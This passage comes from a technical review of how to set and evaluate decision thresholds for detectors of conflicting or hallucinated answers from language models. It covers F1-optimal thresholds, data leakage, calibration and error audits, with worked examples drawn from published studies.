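The fourth rule sets a cap on the false positive rate and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that cap. It suits teams with a fixed amount of reviewing time, and it needs labels only for non-conflicts. It does not guarantee any particular recall.

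These rules can disagree even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. For example, a set of 1,000 cases might contain 190 conflicts, with 100 cases scoring 0.8, 100 scoring 0.4, 200 scoring 0.2 and 600 scoring 0.05.

| Flag scores of at least | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Recall − false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 80% | 42% | 2.5% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
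| 0.4 | 60% | 63% | 9.9% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 84% | 29.6% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 100% | 100% | 0.32 | 0 |

The default threshold of 0.5 and a 5% cap on false alarms both flag only the top group. Flagging the top two groups gives the highest F1, and flagging the top three gives the highest Youden index. A team that knows how much harm each kind of error does can calculate the threshold from that instead.

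### Keeping a cap on false alarms

A cap on the false positive rate is hard to respect because the evaluator can only estimate that rate from a sample. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a margin to allow for this. Its detectors look for wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, so a false positive is a valid solution that the detector rejects. The team scored 100 valid solutions to find a threshold that would reject at most 5% of future valid solutions.

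The team allowed a 10% chance of breaking the cap, so they used the second-highest of the 100 scores as the threshold and rejected only solutions that scored above it. The binomial distribution puts the chance of breaking the cap at 3.7% with this threshold and 11.8% with the third-highest score. With a threshold that five of the 100 exceed, the chance is 62%, because that threshold is too low if the sample happens to contain few high-scoring solutions.

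One of the two detectors collected 16 verdicts from a language model on each whole solution and counted the rejections. At least two of the 100 valid solutions received 16 rejections, so the threshold was 16. No solution could exceed that, so the detector caught none of the 58 wrong solutions in the test. The other detector collected 16 verdicts on each suspected error and used the highest count for any one error in the solution. It caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones.

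The size of the cap can also change which detector is best. Pawar and colleagues measured recall at caps from 1% to 15%. On AmbigQA, a score based on token probabilities across ten answers had the highest recall at caps of 1% to 3%. At higher caps, a score that multiplies the main answer's uncertainty by its disagreement with the other answers did better. Raising the cap from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on three of the seven collections and hardly any more on two others. The results at the strictest caps are fragile because even the largest collections had only 200 cases, or 40 in each of the five folds. A 1% cap allows no false alarms among 40 cases, so recall depends on the score of the single highest-scoring correct answer.

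### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

For calibrated scores, there is an exact relation between the highest F1 a detector can reach and the threshold that reaches it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the threshold is half the F1. The proof is short if F1 is written in terms of the number of flags (TP + FP) and the number of conflicts (TP + FN):

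F1 = 2TP / (flags + conflicts)

Suppose the detector flags some set of cases, and consider flagging n more, all with score s. Because the scores are calibrated, sn of these are conflicts. True positives rise by sn and flags by n, while the number of conflicts in the data stays the same:

new F1 = (2TP + 2sn) / (flags + conflicts + n)

Adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions gives a fraction between them. Here the two fractions are the old F1 and 2sn/n, which equals 2s, so flagging another group raises F1 exactly when s is more than half the current F1. By the same argument, dropping a flagged group raises F1 exactly when its score is less than half the current F1. At the best threshold neither change can raise F1, so every flagged case scores at least half the best F1 and every other case scores at most half.

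In the example with 1,000 cases, the best F1 is 0.62, so the best threshold is half of that, 0.31. The detector should flag the cases scored 0.4, although most of them are not conflicts, and leave those scored 0.2. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect detector.

The rule doesn't hold exactly for the seven answers. Half of 0.86 is 0.43, and a threshold of 0.43 would miss conflict D, which scores 0.4. The theorem requires calibrated scores and enough cases for the share of conflicts at each score to match that score, and seven answers provide neither. Lipton and colleagues also give a version for uncalibrated scores, in which the detector should flag an answer if the ratio of conflicts to non-conflicts at its score is at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), calculated at the best threshold.

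An evaluator can calculate the threshold from calibrated scores, or find it by trying every threshold on labelled data. The second method also works with raw scores, because only their order matters. Ye and colleagues proved that no classifier has a higher F1 than one that applies the right threshold to the true probabilities, and that any score that puts the cases in the same order does equally well.

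The theorem implies that whether the detector should flag a case depends on the other cases in the batch as well as the case's own score. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging it. If all the others in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3 and the detector shouldn't flag the case.

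A calibrated detector with no information scores every case at the base rate π. As the previous section showed, it gets its best F1 by flagging everything, however rare conflicts are. This is consistent with the theorem, because half of the flag-everything F1 is π/(1 + π), which is always below π, so every case scores above the threshold.

Lipton and colleagues found this behaviour in a system that tags medical papers with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. They chose a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 over all terms. The system had learned nothing useful about some rare terms, such as "Platypus". The best F1 for that term was 0.00047, so its threshold was 0.00023, and the system applied rare terms like it to more than a third of the test papers. A conflict detector with a separate threshold for each subject area could likewise flag a large share of answers in any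 area where its scores are uninformative.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set overstates the detector's F1, because the choice partly fits chance patterns in that set. For example, suppose a detector with no information randomly ranks a test set of two conflicts (C) and two non-conflicts (N). The six possible orders are equally likely.

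| Order, highest score first | Best F1 over all thresholds |
| --- | --- |
| C C N N | 1.00 |
| C N C N | 0.80 |
| N C C N | 0.80 |
| C N N C | 0.67 |
| N C N C | 0.67 |
| N N C C | 0.67 |

The last column averages 0.77. A threshold fixed in advance would average at most 0.67, the F1 from flagging everything, so searching for the best threshold added 0.10 even though the detector's scores carry no information about which answers are wrong. The 0.86 for the seven answers has the same flaw, because the table that produced it used their labels.

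Levis and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 1,000 simulated studies of each size from the pooled answers of 44,503 people to a depression questionnaire. In studies of 100 people, about ten of them depressed, recall at the cutoff with the highest Youden index averaged 6.4 percentage points too high, compared with 1.8 points in studies of 1,000. The false positive rate was within one percentage point of its true value at every size. They also describe an earlier study of another questionnaire, in which the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 across samples of 100 people.

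The inflation depends mainly on the number of conflicts. As *RUBRIC* (2026) notes, F1 moves in jumps of about one divided by the number of positive cases, so when there are few conflicts, removing one can change which threshold gives the highest F1. Ye and colleagues derive bounds suggesting that rare classes require more data to choose a reliable threshold from a sample.

Choosing thresholds on the test items raised the median F1 of the detector in *Just Ask Jev* from 0.822 to 0.849. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) made the same comparison for classifiers of pneumonia in children and found that a threshold chosen on the test labels gave a balanced accuracy 0.083 higher, on average, than one chosen on validation data. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the validation and test images, which a threshold chosen on validation data can't account for.

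The remedy is to choose the threshold on validation data and keep it fixed for testing. *HIVE* (2026), which detects hallucinations in language models that generate text by diffusion, picks the threshold with the best F1 or Youden index on its validation set and applies it unchanged to the test set. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* chooses the thresholds for its main results on the evaluation data, and uses the 100 valid solutions to illustrate what a user would have to do instead.

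### Leakage between training and test data

A separate test set doesn't help if it contains near-copies of the training data. This is a common problem for probes, because researchers often sample several answers to each question. If they then assign answers to the training and test sets at random, most questions end up in both. With ten answers per question and 75% of answers in the training set, the share of questions in both is:

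1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.944

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found that 92.6% to 95.7% of the questions its models knew were affected in practice, and named two published detectors whose code splits the data this way. Keeping all answers to a question in the same set avoids this problem. Both ways of splitting produce training and test sets of almost the same size, so readers can't tell from the totals which one a paper used.

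Training and test questions can overlap even when they are different, if they concern the same person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), one probe's AUROC on questions about scientists was 0.730 when each scientist appeared on only one side of the split and 0.904 when the team split the questions at random. On a larger version of the collection, it rose from 0.646 to 0.810. Overlap may not explain the whole gain, because one procedure used cross-validation and the other a single test set. Another probe rose only from 0.908 to 0.917, so the effect of leakage can evidently be large for one detector and negligible for another on the same data.

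Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a collection that stores each question twice, once with a passage that contradicts the model's memory and once with a passage that doesn't. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe is tested on near-copies of its training examples that have the opposite label. At one layer of the model, the probe's accuracy was 24%, far below chance. Splitting by question raised it to 56%.

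### A detector of outdated answers

The study of outdated office-holders by Hossain and colleagues has all of these problems. Their probe is meant to recognise questions where the model can give the new name but is more likely to give the old one. It is a logistic regression on the model's activations at one layer as it processes the question without a date. They chose the layer where copying in activations from the dated version of the question changed the answer most often.

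The team assigned each whole subject, such as a company or country, to the training, validation, calibration or test set. They stratified the split so that rarer offices, such as head of state, appear in each set. They also put different subjects with the same name, such as two places called Fântânele, in the same set, so that no question appears word for word in more than one set.

AUROC fell for all four models when the team fixed two leaks, one from shared subjects and one from calibrating on the cases used for scoring. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fell the most, from 0.601 to 0.467. The other three fell by 0.03 to 0.06, and any one of those falls could be due to chance, because test sets with so few conflicts produce large standard errors.

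Calibration can affect AUROC even though AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The team used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the labels. Where a non-conflict scores above a conflict, the method averages their labels and gives both the same score. If it were fitted to the seven answers, it would give B, C and D a score of 2/3 each. The two wrongly ordered pairs would become ties, and AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92 without any new information. Isotonic regression has no such advantage when it is fitted on separate data, so we can't blame the fall to 0.467 on shared subjects alone.

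With the leaks fixed, the threshold rules failed too. For the smallest model, the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation set caught none of the 32 conflicts in the test set. For the other three models, it caught 21% to 33%. False alarms could be kept at or below 5% for every model, but only with even lower recall.

In theory, an uninformative detector should flag everything, yet the threshold chosen on the validation set was high. It must have been above 0.15, because at 0.15 the probe did catch one test conflict. The likely cause of the high threshold is luck among the highest-scoring cases, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. The validation set had 35 conflicts among 1,306 cases, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 70/1,341, or 0.052. Flagging a single case that happens to be a conflict gives 2/36, or 0.056, which is enough to make a very high threshold look best.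 Lipton and colleagues saw this in simulations with a million cases, where the chosen threshold went from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing as conflicts became rarer.

At the study's main threshold of 0.15, the results on the 1,337 test cases were:

| Model | Conflicts | Flagged | Correctly flagged | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 32 | 7 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
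| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39 | 38 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 146 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 85 | 13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In the Mistral counts worked through earlier, the probe's precision is only 11%, and its accuracy is lower than that of a program that never flags anything. The probe beats the flag-everything baseline, so it provides some information, but too little to help a reviewer much.

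### Calibrated scores that rank poorly

The same probes are well calibrated by the usual measure, expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the mean score and the share of conflicts in groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by group size. It was below 0.02 for all four models. In other words, cases with an average score of 5% were conflicts about 5% of the time.

A program can be well calibrated without detecting anything. If it gave all 1,337 Mistral cases a score of 0.053, the base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated and its AUROC would be 0.5. Hossain and colleagues make this point about their own result, and it can be checked against the Brier scores they report. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label (1 for a conflict, 0 for a non-conflict), so lower is better. A constant score equal to the base rate π gets π(1 −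 π), which is 0.050 for Mistral, while the probe got 0.053. For the two Qwen models, the constant scores get 0.023 and 0.028, and the probes got 0.024 and 0.029. By this measure, all three probes did slightly worse than giving every case the base rate.

The false alarms suggest that the probe had learned to recognise the type of office. For Mistral, it flagged 29% of the non-conflicts about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives, but only 6% to 13% of those about other offices. Those two kinds of office also have the strongest conflict signal per record in the benchmark. A probe that recognises the office and gives each question the average rate for that office can be well calibrated but provide almost no information about the individual question.

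The average calibration error can also be low when the scores of flagged cases are poorly calibrated, because most cases score far lower and largely determine the average. If Mistral's scores above 0.15 were calibrated, at least 15% of the 146 flagged cases would be conflicts, but only 11% were. With so few cases, some of that shortfall may be chance.

A detector can also have a low calibration error but a poor AUROC. In tests on small models, Cherif found that semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error of six detectors, 0.083, after its scores were reversed to point in the right direction, but its AUROC was only 0.527. A detector based on agreement between sampled answers had a better AUROC, 0.638, but a calibration error of 0.372. Its scores were far too low, since answers it scored between 0.05 and 0.20 were wrong 39% to 69% of the time.

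Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. An evaluator can use labelled data to rescale the scores, or just move the threshold, without changing the detector's ranking. Neither step helps when the ranking is poor, because the conflicts stay mixed in with the non-conflicts.

### Thresholds carried over from other data

So far the validation and test cases have come from the same collection. A team that adopts a published detector often has no labels for its own data and has to use a threshold from elsewhere. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested how well that worked for 11 detectors of the time. They scored whether generated text was faithful to a source, on nine collections of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. For each collection, Opitz fitted a logistic curve on the other eight to turn the detector's score x into a probability:

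p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The decision threshold was p = 0.5. The mean AUROC was 73.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the mean accuracy was 64.0%, but the two metrics aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of borrowing the threshold. Curves fitted on 80% of the same collection and tested on the rest had a mean accuracy of 72.3%, so borrowing the threshold lowered mean accuracy by about eight points.

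The best detector also changed with the metric. ANLI, a large entailment model, had the highest AUROC, at 81.5 against 80.7 for Q2, which generates questions and compares the answers. Q2 had the highest accuracy, at 75.0% against 74.0% for ANLI. Both leads are small, and the two detectors tied at 40.7 when Opitz corrected for chance agreement using Cohen's kappa.

Some of the other changes in rank come from base rates. On one collection of summaries, BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had the worst AUROC of the 11 detectors, 49.3, but the second-best accuracy, 89.8%. Three other detectors also had an accuracy of exactly 89.8%, so all four had probably given every summary the same label, which was correct for 89.8% of them. One of those three, BLEURT, had an accuracy of 18.4% on another collection, where it had apparently given every summary the less common label. Opitz concludes that AUROC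 alone is too optimistic about how detectors perform in use. The results support that, but a detector can also rank highly on accuracy while giving every summary the same label.

Cherif found a more extreme case in 2026. Thresholds chosen for the highest F1 on science questions, where the small models were wrong 93% of the time, gave an average F1 of 0.82 on open-domain questions. On common-sense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong, the same thresholds gave an F1 of 0.06, about what flagging every answer would give. Even on the science questions, their F1 was 0.85, below the 0.96 that flagging every answer would have given, so the search probably hadn't tried a threshold low enough to flag every answer.

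Cherif concludes that users need to set thresholds on data like their own, as do Pawar and colleagues. This may not take many labels. *Just Ask Jev* fitted the threshold on ten randomly chosen items from each benchmark and tested it on the rest, repeating the draw 200 times. The default threshold gave an F1 of 0.706, and fitting on half of each benchmark raised it to 0.822. Fitting on ten items gave a median F1 of 0.793, three quarters of that gain. Ten items would help far less with a problem like outdated office-holders, since at a base rate of 5% a random sample of ten contains no conflicts 60% of the time.

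## Errors close to the threshold

Even with a good ranking and a well-chosen threshold, a detector makes mistakes, some of them close to the threshold. A near-threshold error is a wrong decision about an answer whose score lies within a chosen distance of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a distance of 0.1, this includes any error with a score from 0.4 to 0.6. In the seven-answer example, the missed conflict D (0.4) qualifies, but the false alarm B (0.7) does not. Moving the threshold slightly can correct such errors, but often only by creating others.

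### Listing the errors and their neighbours

The list should also include correct decisions in the same band, because a new threshold could reverse those too. The eight cases below use invented scores and a threshold of 0.5. The sentences about boats come from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced a widely used collection of sentence pairs.

| Score | Statements | Conflict label | Result |
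| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | The mayor resigned in May. / The mayor has never resigned. | yes | true positive |
| 0.56 | A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean. / A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. | no | false positive |
| 0.55 | The bridge opened in 1931. / The bridge opened in 1951. | yes | true positive |
| 0.53 | The lake is 12.4 km long. / The lake is 12 km long. | no | false positive |
| 0.51 | The novel has one narrator. / The novel has two narrators. | yes | true positive |
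| 0.48 | The trial enrolled 412 patients. / The trial enrolled 421 patients. | yes | false negative |
| 0.45 | The film won two awards. / The film won an award for its score. | no | true negative |
| 0.42 | Entry to the museum is free. / Entry to the museum is free on Sundays. | yes | false negative |

Lowering the threshold to 0.48 catches the conflict about the trial without adding a false alarm, which reduces the errors from four to three. Lowering it to 0.42 also catches the conflict about the museum but adds a false alarm about the film, so the total stays at three. Raising the threshold just above 0.53 removes the false alarm about the lake but misses the conflict about the novel. Raising it above 0.56 also removes the false alarm about the boats but misses the conflict about the bridge. Both increases leave the total at four. Only the error about the trial can be corrected without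 causing another, and the evaluator would need to confirm that correction on other data.

A distance of 0.1 from the threshold means little if the scores aren't probabilities. For a score such as semantic entropy, the evaluator can use ranks instead and examine, for example, the 5% of cases ranked closest to the threshold on either side.

A low threshold also produces errors close to it that need no further explanation. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.2, about three quarters of the cases that score around 0.25 will be false alarms. Choosing that threshold means accepting these false alarms in return for fewer misses.

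Detectors tend to make more errors when they are uncertain, but the tendency can be modest. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 "decision models" identify why the search results for a query disagree. These models return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The test used 406 of the 458 queries in the benchmark from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which experts had labelled with five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Each model's answer was the type with the highest probability, and the lower that probability, the more uncertain the choice. This probability separated correct choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.76, depending on the model.

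### Finding the cause of each error

The four errors in the table have three different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **An unclear label.** The labelling rule does not cover the case, or an annotator misapplied it. The rule behind the table would have to say whether rounding counts as a conflict (the lake) and whether partial disagreement does (the museum). The remedy is to write a clearer rule and relabel.
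- **An unclear case.** The texts lack the information that would decide the label. The boat sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and otherwise they don't. The remedy is more context, if any exists.
- **A weak detector.** The rule and the texts settle the matter, and the detector is wrong. A trial cannot have enrolled both 412 and 421 patients. The remedy is a better detector.

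To tell these apart, two people can reread each case without seeing its score or original label, and write down a label and a reason. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adds a second round in which annotators judge whether the reasons are valid. It counts a label given for an invalid reason as an error, and different labels given for valid reasons as genuine variation. The annotators made 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations, covering 500 sentence pairs. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but people did better.

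The readers should also check some decisions scored as correct. If they reread only the errors, every label they change turns an error into a correct decision, so the detector's results can only improve. They would also miss wrong labels that match wrong decisions, because those decisions are scored as correct.

### Related statements that do not contradict each other

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) counts two sentences as conflicting only if they concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true. This strict rule excludes most pairs that merely share a subject, but it doesn't settle the case of the boats, because nobody knows whether the two sentences concern the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* explains why no general assumption about this helps. If annotators always assume that two sentences describe one event, a sentence about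 Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about having a sandwich for lunch, but if they never assume it, only broad statements can contradict each other.

Detectors often raise false alarms on such pairs. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that answers questions from uploaded documents. Before the system stores a new passage, GPT-4o mini compares it with similar passages from other files, and a person resolves any conflict the model reports. The team tested the model's conflict detection on FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence.

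| Relation between claim and evidence | Pairs | Flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence refutes the claim (conflict) | 450 | 374 | 83.1% |
| Evidence supports the claim | 450 | 51 | 11.3% |
| Not enough information | 150 | 46 | 30.7% |

The pairs with too little information made up a quarter of the non-conflicts but almost half of the false alarms. Precision was 79.4% and F1 was 0.812, but both depend on the mix of pairs. If 450 of the 600 non-conflicts had been pairs with too little information and 150 had been supported claims, the same error rates on each type of pair would have given about 155 false alarms, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 0.76. Searches for related passages are likely to return many pairs with too little information.

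On SICK, a collection of simpler sentence pairs, precision was 95.5%, and 19 of the 20 false alarms were "neutral" pairs, in which neither sentence supports or contradicts the other. Some of them may be labelling problems. *NeuralLog* (2021) points out that SICK labels a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one as neutral, but a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one as a contradiction. Both labels are reasonable, depending on whether the two sentences describe the same man, but they follow different rules. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a hand-corrected part of SICK in which 409 of 3,016 labels differ from the originals. (The correctors had deliberately checked suspicious types of pair, so the error rate in the whole collection may be lower.)

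Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. Zahweh and colleagues' system has a second judge that checks the passages retrieved for a question. Its prompt allows a conflict only if the entity, time period and attribute are the same and the values are mutually exclusive. This judge flagged 49% of SICK's neutral pairs, while the first judge flagged 13%.

### Partial conflicts and the effect of the threshold

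Two long passages may agree on most points and differ on one. To measure how this affects detection, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, had a language model write pairs of passages from four facts each, with one, two or three of the facts altered in one passage. GPT-4 detected 71% of the conflicts with one altered fact, 98% of those with two and 97% of those with three. Llama-3 8B, a smaller model, detected 55%, 86% and 93%. These models are now old, but nearly every detector in the study missed more conflicts when only one fact was altered.

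All of those pairs had the label "conflict", however slight the disagreement, but readers also notice how strong a conflict is. When two annotators rated how strongly such passages conflicted, their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of altered facts. If a detector's score rises with the strength of a conflict, mild conflicts will score near the threshold, and lowering it should catch those the detector missed.

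Cheng and colleagues also tested this with a simpler kind of conflict, in which two passages give different answers to the same question. They asked language models to rate each conflict from 1 (minor) to 5 (major), or 0 for none, and divided the rating by 5 to get a score. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on short passages, with approximate counts for 200 conflicts and 100 non-conflicts in the last two columns. This 2:1 ratio follows from the study's results for a detector that flagged nearly every pair and had a precision of 67%.

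| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Misses per 200 conflicts | False alarms per 100 non-conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 95.7% | 56.7% | 87 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 66.7% | 67 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 94.9% | 73.5% | 53 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 94.4% | 78.0% | 44 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 82.4% | 35 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from the highest to the lowest setting raises recall by 26 percentage points, while precision stays close to 95%. At the lowest threshold, the detector finds about 52 more conflicts and raises about five more false alarms, so most of the misses with intermediate ratings here result from where the threshold is set.

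Precision stays steady even though the false positive rate doubles, from about 5% to 10%. That doubling matters when conflicts are rarer. Among 1,000 cases, 50 of them conflicts, the same change would let the detector find 13 more conflicts but add about 48 false alarms, and precision would fall from 37% to 30%.

About half of the false alarms at the lowest threshold had the top rating of 5, so no threshold on this scale would remove them. Some may have occurred because the prompt covered any contradiction, while the labels recorded only whether the two passages supported different answers. Flagging two passages that name the same answer but disagree about something else would count as a false alarm. The labels also contain errors. They matched the majority view of three annotators on 92% of 200 sampled pairs, and most of the wrong labels came from ambiguous questions such as "who was the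 president of the United States?", which has many correct answers.

A looser threshold sometimes lowers precision more than this. Cheng and colleagues tested two decision rules on a large entailment model, which gives each pair a probability of contradiction, entailment and neutrality. The strict rule flagged a pair if contradiction was the most probable of the three. The loose rule flagged a pair if contradiction was more probable than entailment, so it also flagged many pairs for which neutral was the most probable label. On short passages, the loose rule raised recall from 71.9% to 91.9% and lowered precision from 96.8% to 86.0%. For every 200 conflicts and 100 non-conflicts, that is 40 more conflicts found and 25 more false alarms. An entailment model can rate both partial conflicts and merely related statements as neutral, so a threshold loose enough to catch the partial conflicts also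 flags some of the related statements.

### Opinions, dates and small differences in numbers

Opinions are hard to classify because two incompatible views can both be legitimate. Opinion conflicts had the lowest F1 of the types that *ConflictRAG* distinguishes. Semnani and colleagues describe a simpler mistake. CLAIRE, their detector for Wikipedia, may flag "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round". Both statements can be true even though the beliefs conflict.

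The way a question is asked can move scores for opinion conflicts across the threshold. Khatri and colleagues replaced the choice among five types with a series of yes-or-no questions. One asked whether all the answers in the search results could be correct, and a "yes" counted towards "complementary information". In a development sample, the model Jev 1.13 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary answers and 0.69 for opinions. Both averages are above 0.5, so the model mostly put opinions in the wrong group, labelling 89 of the 102 opinion conflicts in the test queries as complementary.

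A separate question about whether the topic was contested distinguished the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.83). Giving that question priority raised the model's overall accuracy from 47.3% to 63.5% without changing the model or its probabilities. But the model was about as accurate with the original five-way choice, and the new order did not beat the five-way choice for any of the other ten models.

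For dates and numbers, the labelling rule has to specify how much precision matters. A difference of one unit accounted for 23% of the conflicts in WikiCollide, so a detector that dismissed all such differences as rounding would miss many real conflicts. Statements in different forms can also be hard to compare. A lease that ends on 31 December 2026 and a lease that runs for two years may be the same lease, so the legal-document detector in *Time as Structure* (2026) compares dates only with dates and periods only with periods. It found all five planted conflicts in its development set with no false alarms, but the set is tiny and the detector had been adjusted on it. *Time as Structure* also notes that nobody has a clear line between two provisions that contradict each other and two that both apply, so some legal pairs are unclear cases.

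Detectors sometimes identify a small difference but discount it. When Zahweh and colleagues ran PDF documents through their system, the judge found 78.7% of the conflicts. The ones it missed were typically between passages identical except for one name or number, a difference it identified but classified as immaterial. The team had created every conflict in this test by substituting a single answer, so these misses don't show that near-identical passages are harder than others. The judge found only 67.4% of contradictions between independently worded Wikipedia passages. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 detected 80% of conflicts when one passage was a lightly edited copy of the other, and 69% when the passages were written separately.

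### What an audit of ConflictScore found

ConflictScore, a method by Liu and colleagues, marks each claim against each document. It shows how much of a detector's apparent error can come from the labels. The method counts a document as support even if it supports only part of a claim, so that a balanced answer isn't penalised for covering both sides. When the team removed this rule and reran 100 cases, the only net change was one fewer false alarm.

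The test collection, ConflictBench, combines several older collections. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as its language model, ConflictScore had an F1 of 0.939, against 0.72 for flagging everything. Its published rates correspond to these counts:

| Collection | Source of the conflicts | Conflicts | Missed | Non-conflicts | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContraQA | passages rewritten to contradict the original | 424 | 40 | 374 | 0 |
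| MacNoise (two sets) | passages altered to support a false answer | 210 | 18 | 200 | 10 |
| AmbigDocs | people, places or things that share a name | 291 | 46 | 360 | 0 |
| ConflictingQA | web pages on both sides of a controversy | 355 | 23 | 79 | 13 |
| Total | | 1,280 | 127 | 1,013 | 23 |

False alarms were rare largely because of how the non-conflicts were chosen. In every collection except ConflictingQA, a non-conflict consists of a claim, one document that supports it and two random documents from other questions. Those random documents are much easier to dismiss than the related but inconclusive evidence that led to so many false alarms from Zahweh and colleagues' judge. The false positive rate was 16% on ConflictingQA, which uses only real web pages, and 1% on the rest.

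Changing the language model had much the same effect as moving a threshold. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ConflictScore missed 107 conflicts instead of 127 and raised 51 false alarms instead of 23. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.939 to 0.937.

Liu and colleagues then examined 50 of the 150 errors, chosen at random, and sorted them by cause:

- 28 came from wrong or outdated labels
- 11 came from a document that was inconsistent within itself
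- 6 were errors of inference by the language model
- 5 came from ambiguous or mismatched entities

If the sample is representative, about 84 of the 150 errors come from wrong labels. With only 50 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Counting all 84 as correct decisions would raise accuracy from 93.5% to 97.1%, but this would overstate it because a wrong label doesn't always mean that the detector was right, and the team did not audit the 2,143 decisions that agreed with the labels. In one example, the claim is that surfing will join the Olympics. The document lists sports that applied for inclusion in 2008, and the quoted part doesn't mention surfing. The label "supports" is wrong, but the detector's answer, "contradicts", also looks doubtful because "irrelevant" would fit better.

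One example of an entity error could equally be a labelling problem. The claim is that a man called Thomas Douglas acquired a land grant named Assiniboia, while the document describes Thomas Monteath Douglas, an officer in the Bengal Army. The document is labelled as contradicting the claim, but the detector marked it as irrelevant. The detector is right under the strict rule that both statements must concern the same fact. AmbigDocs counts such pairs as conflicts because a question about "Thomas Douglas" has a different answer for each man. This may be one reason ConflictScore missed 16% of the conflicts in AmbigDocs, the highest miss rate of any collection in the table.

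The inference errors show the detector's weakness most clearly. One document says that Brownsea Island "lies in Christine Ohuruogu", because someone had replaced the harbour's name with a British sprinter's. The detector still marked the document as supporting the claim that the island is in Poole Harbour.

### Sources that contradict themselves

The 11 inconsistent documents show a limit of giving each document a single label. One claim is that "pled" is a correct past tense of "plead". The document recommends "pleaded" to anyone who wants to avoid criticism, but says that common usage can justify "pled". The document is labelled "contradicts" and the detector answered "supports", and the text gives grounds for both. If this were the only document that contradicted the claim, the detector would miss the conflict. Labelling each sentence or paragraph separately would record both positions.

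Other detectors also do badly when the contradiction is inside one document. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted contradictions in sets of documents and asked four language models, each with two prompts, whether the set contained a conflict. The best combination of model and prompt found 89% of contradictions between two documents, but none found more than 46% of those within one document. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

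In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o found 79% of self-contradictions in a different collection, with a false positive rate of 30%. In the study by Gokul and colleagues, the combination that found 46% also had the best F1. Its false positive rate was about 5%, judging from its published precision and recall. The two results could therefore reflect different operating points as much as different abilities.

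People overlook these contradictions too. Gokul and colleagues showed two expert annotators 100 examples with a contradiction inside one document or between two, and the annotators marked only 84. The team checked the other 16 and judged them contradictory as well. If the labels had come from the annotators alone, a detector's correct flags on those 16 would have counted as false alarms.

### Errors that a new threshold only exchanges

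Lowering the threshold past a group of cases reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the group are labelled conflicts. That share is high for the answer conflicts that Claude 3 Sonnet rated as minor, so lowering the threshold to include them is worthwhile. The share is low for related statements that don't contradict each other. For unclear cases such as the boats, it depends on which reading each annotator happened to prefer. If 20 such pairs all score about 0.55 and half are labelled conflicts, a threshold of 0.5 produces ten false alarms and a threshold of 0.6 produces ten misses. Mixed-up entities and self-contradictory sources cause the same problem when real conflicts have similar scores. Separating them from real conflicts takes new information, such as which Thomas Douglas a page describes.

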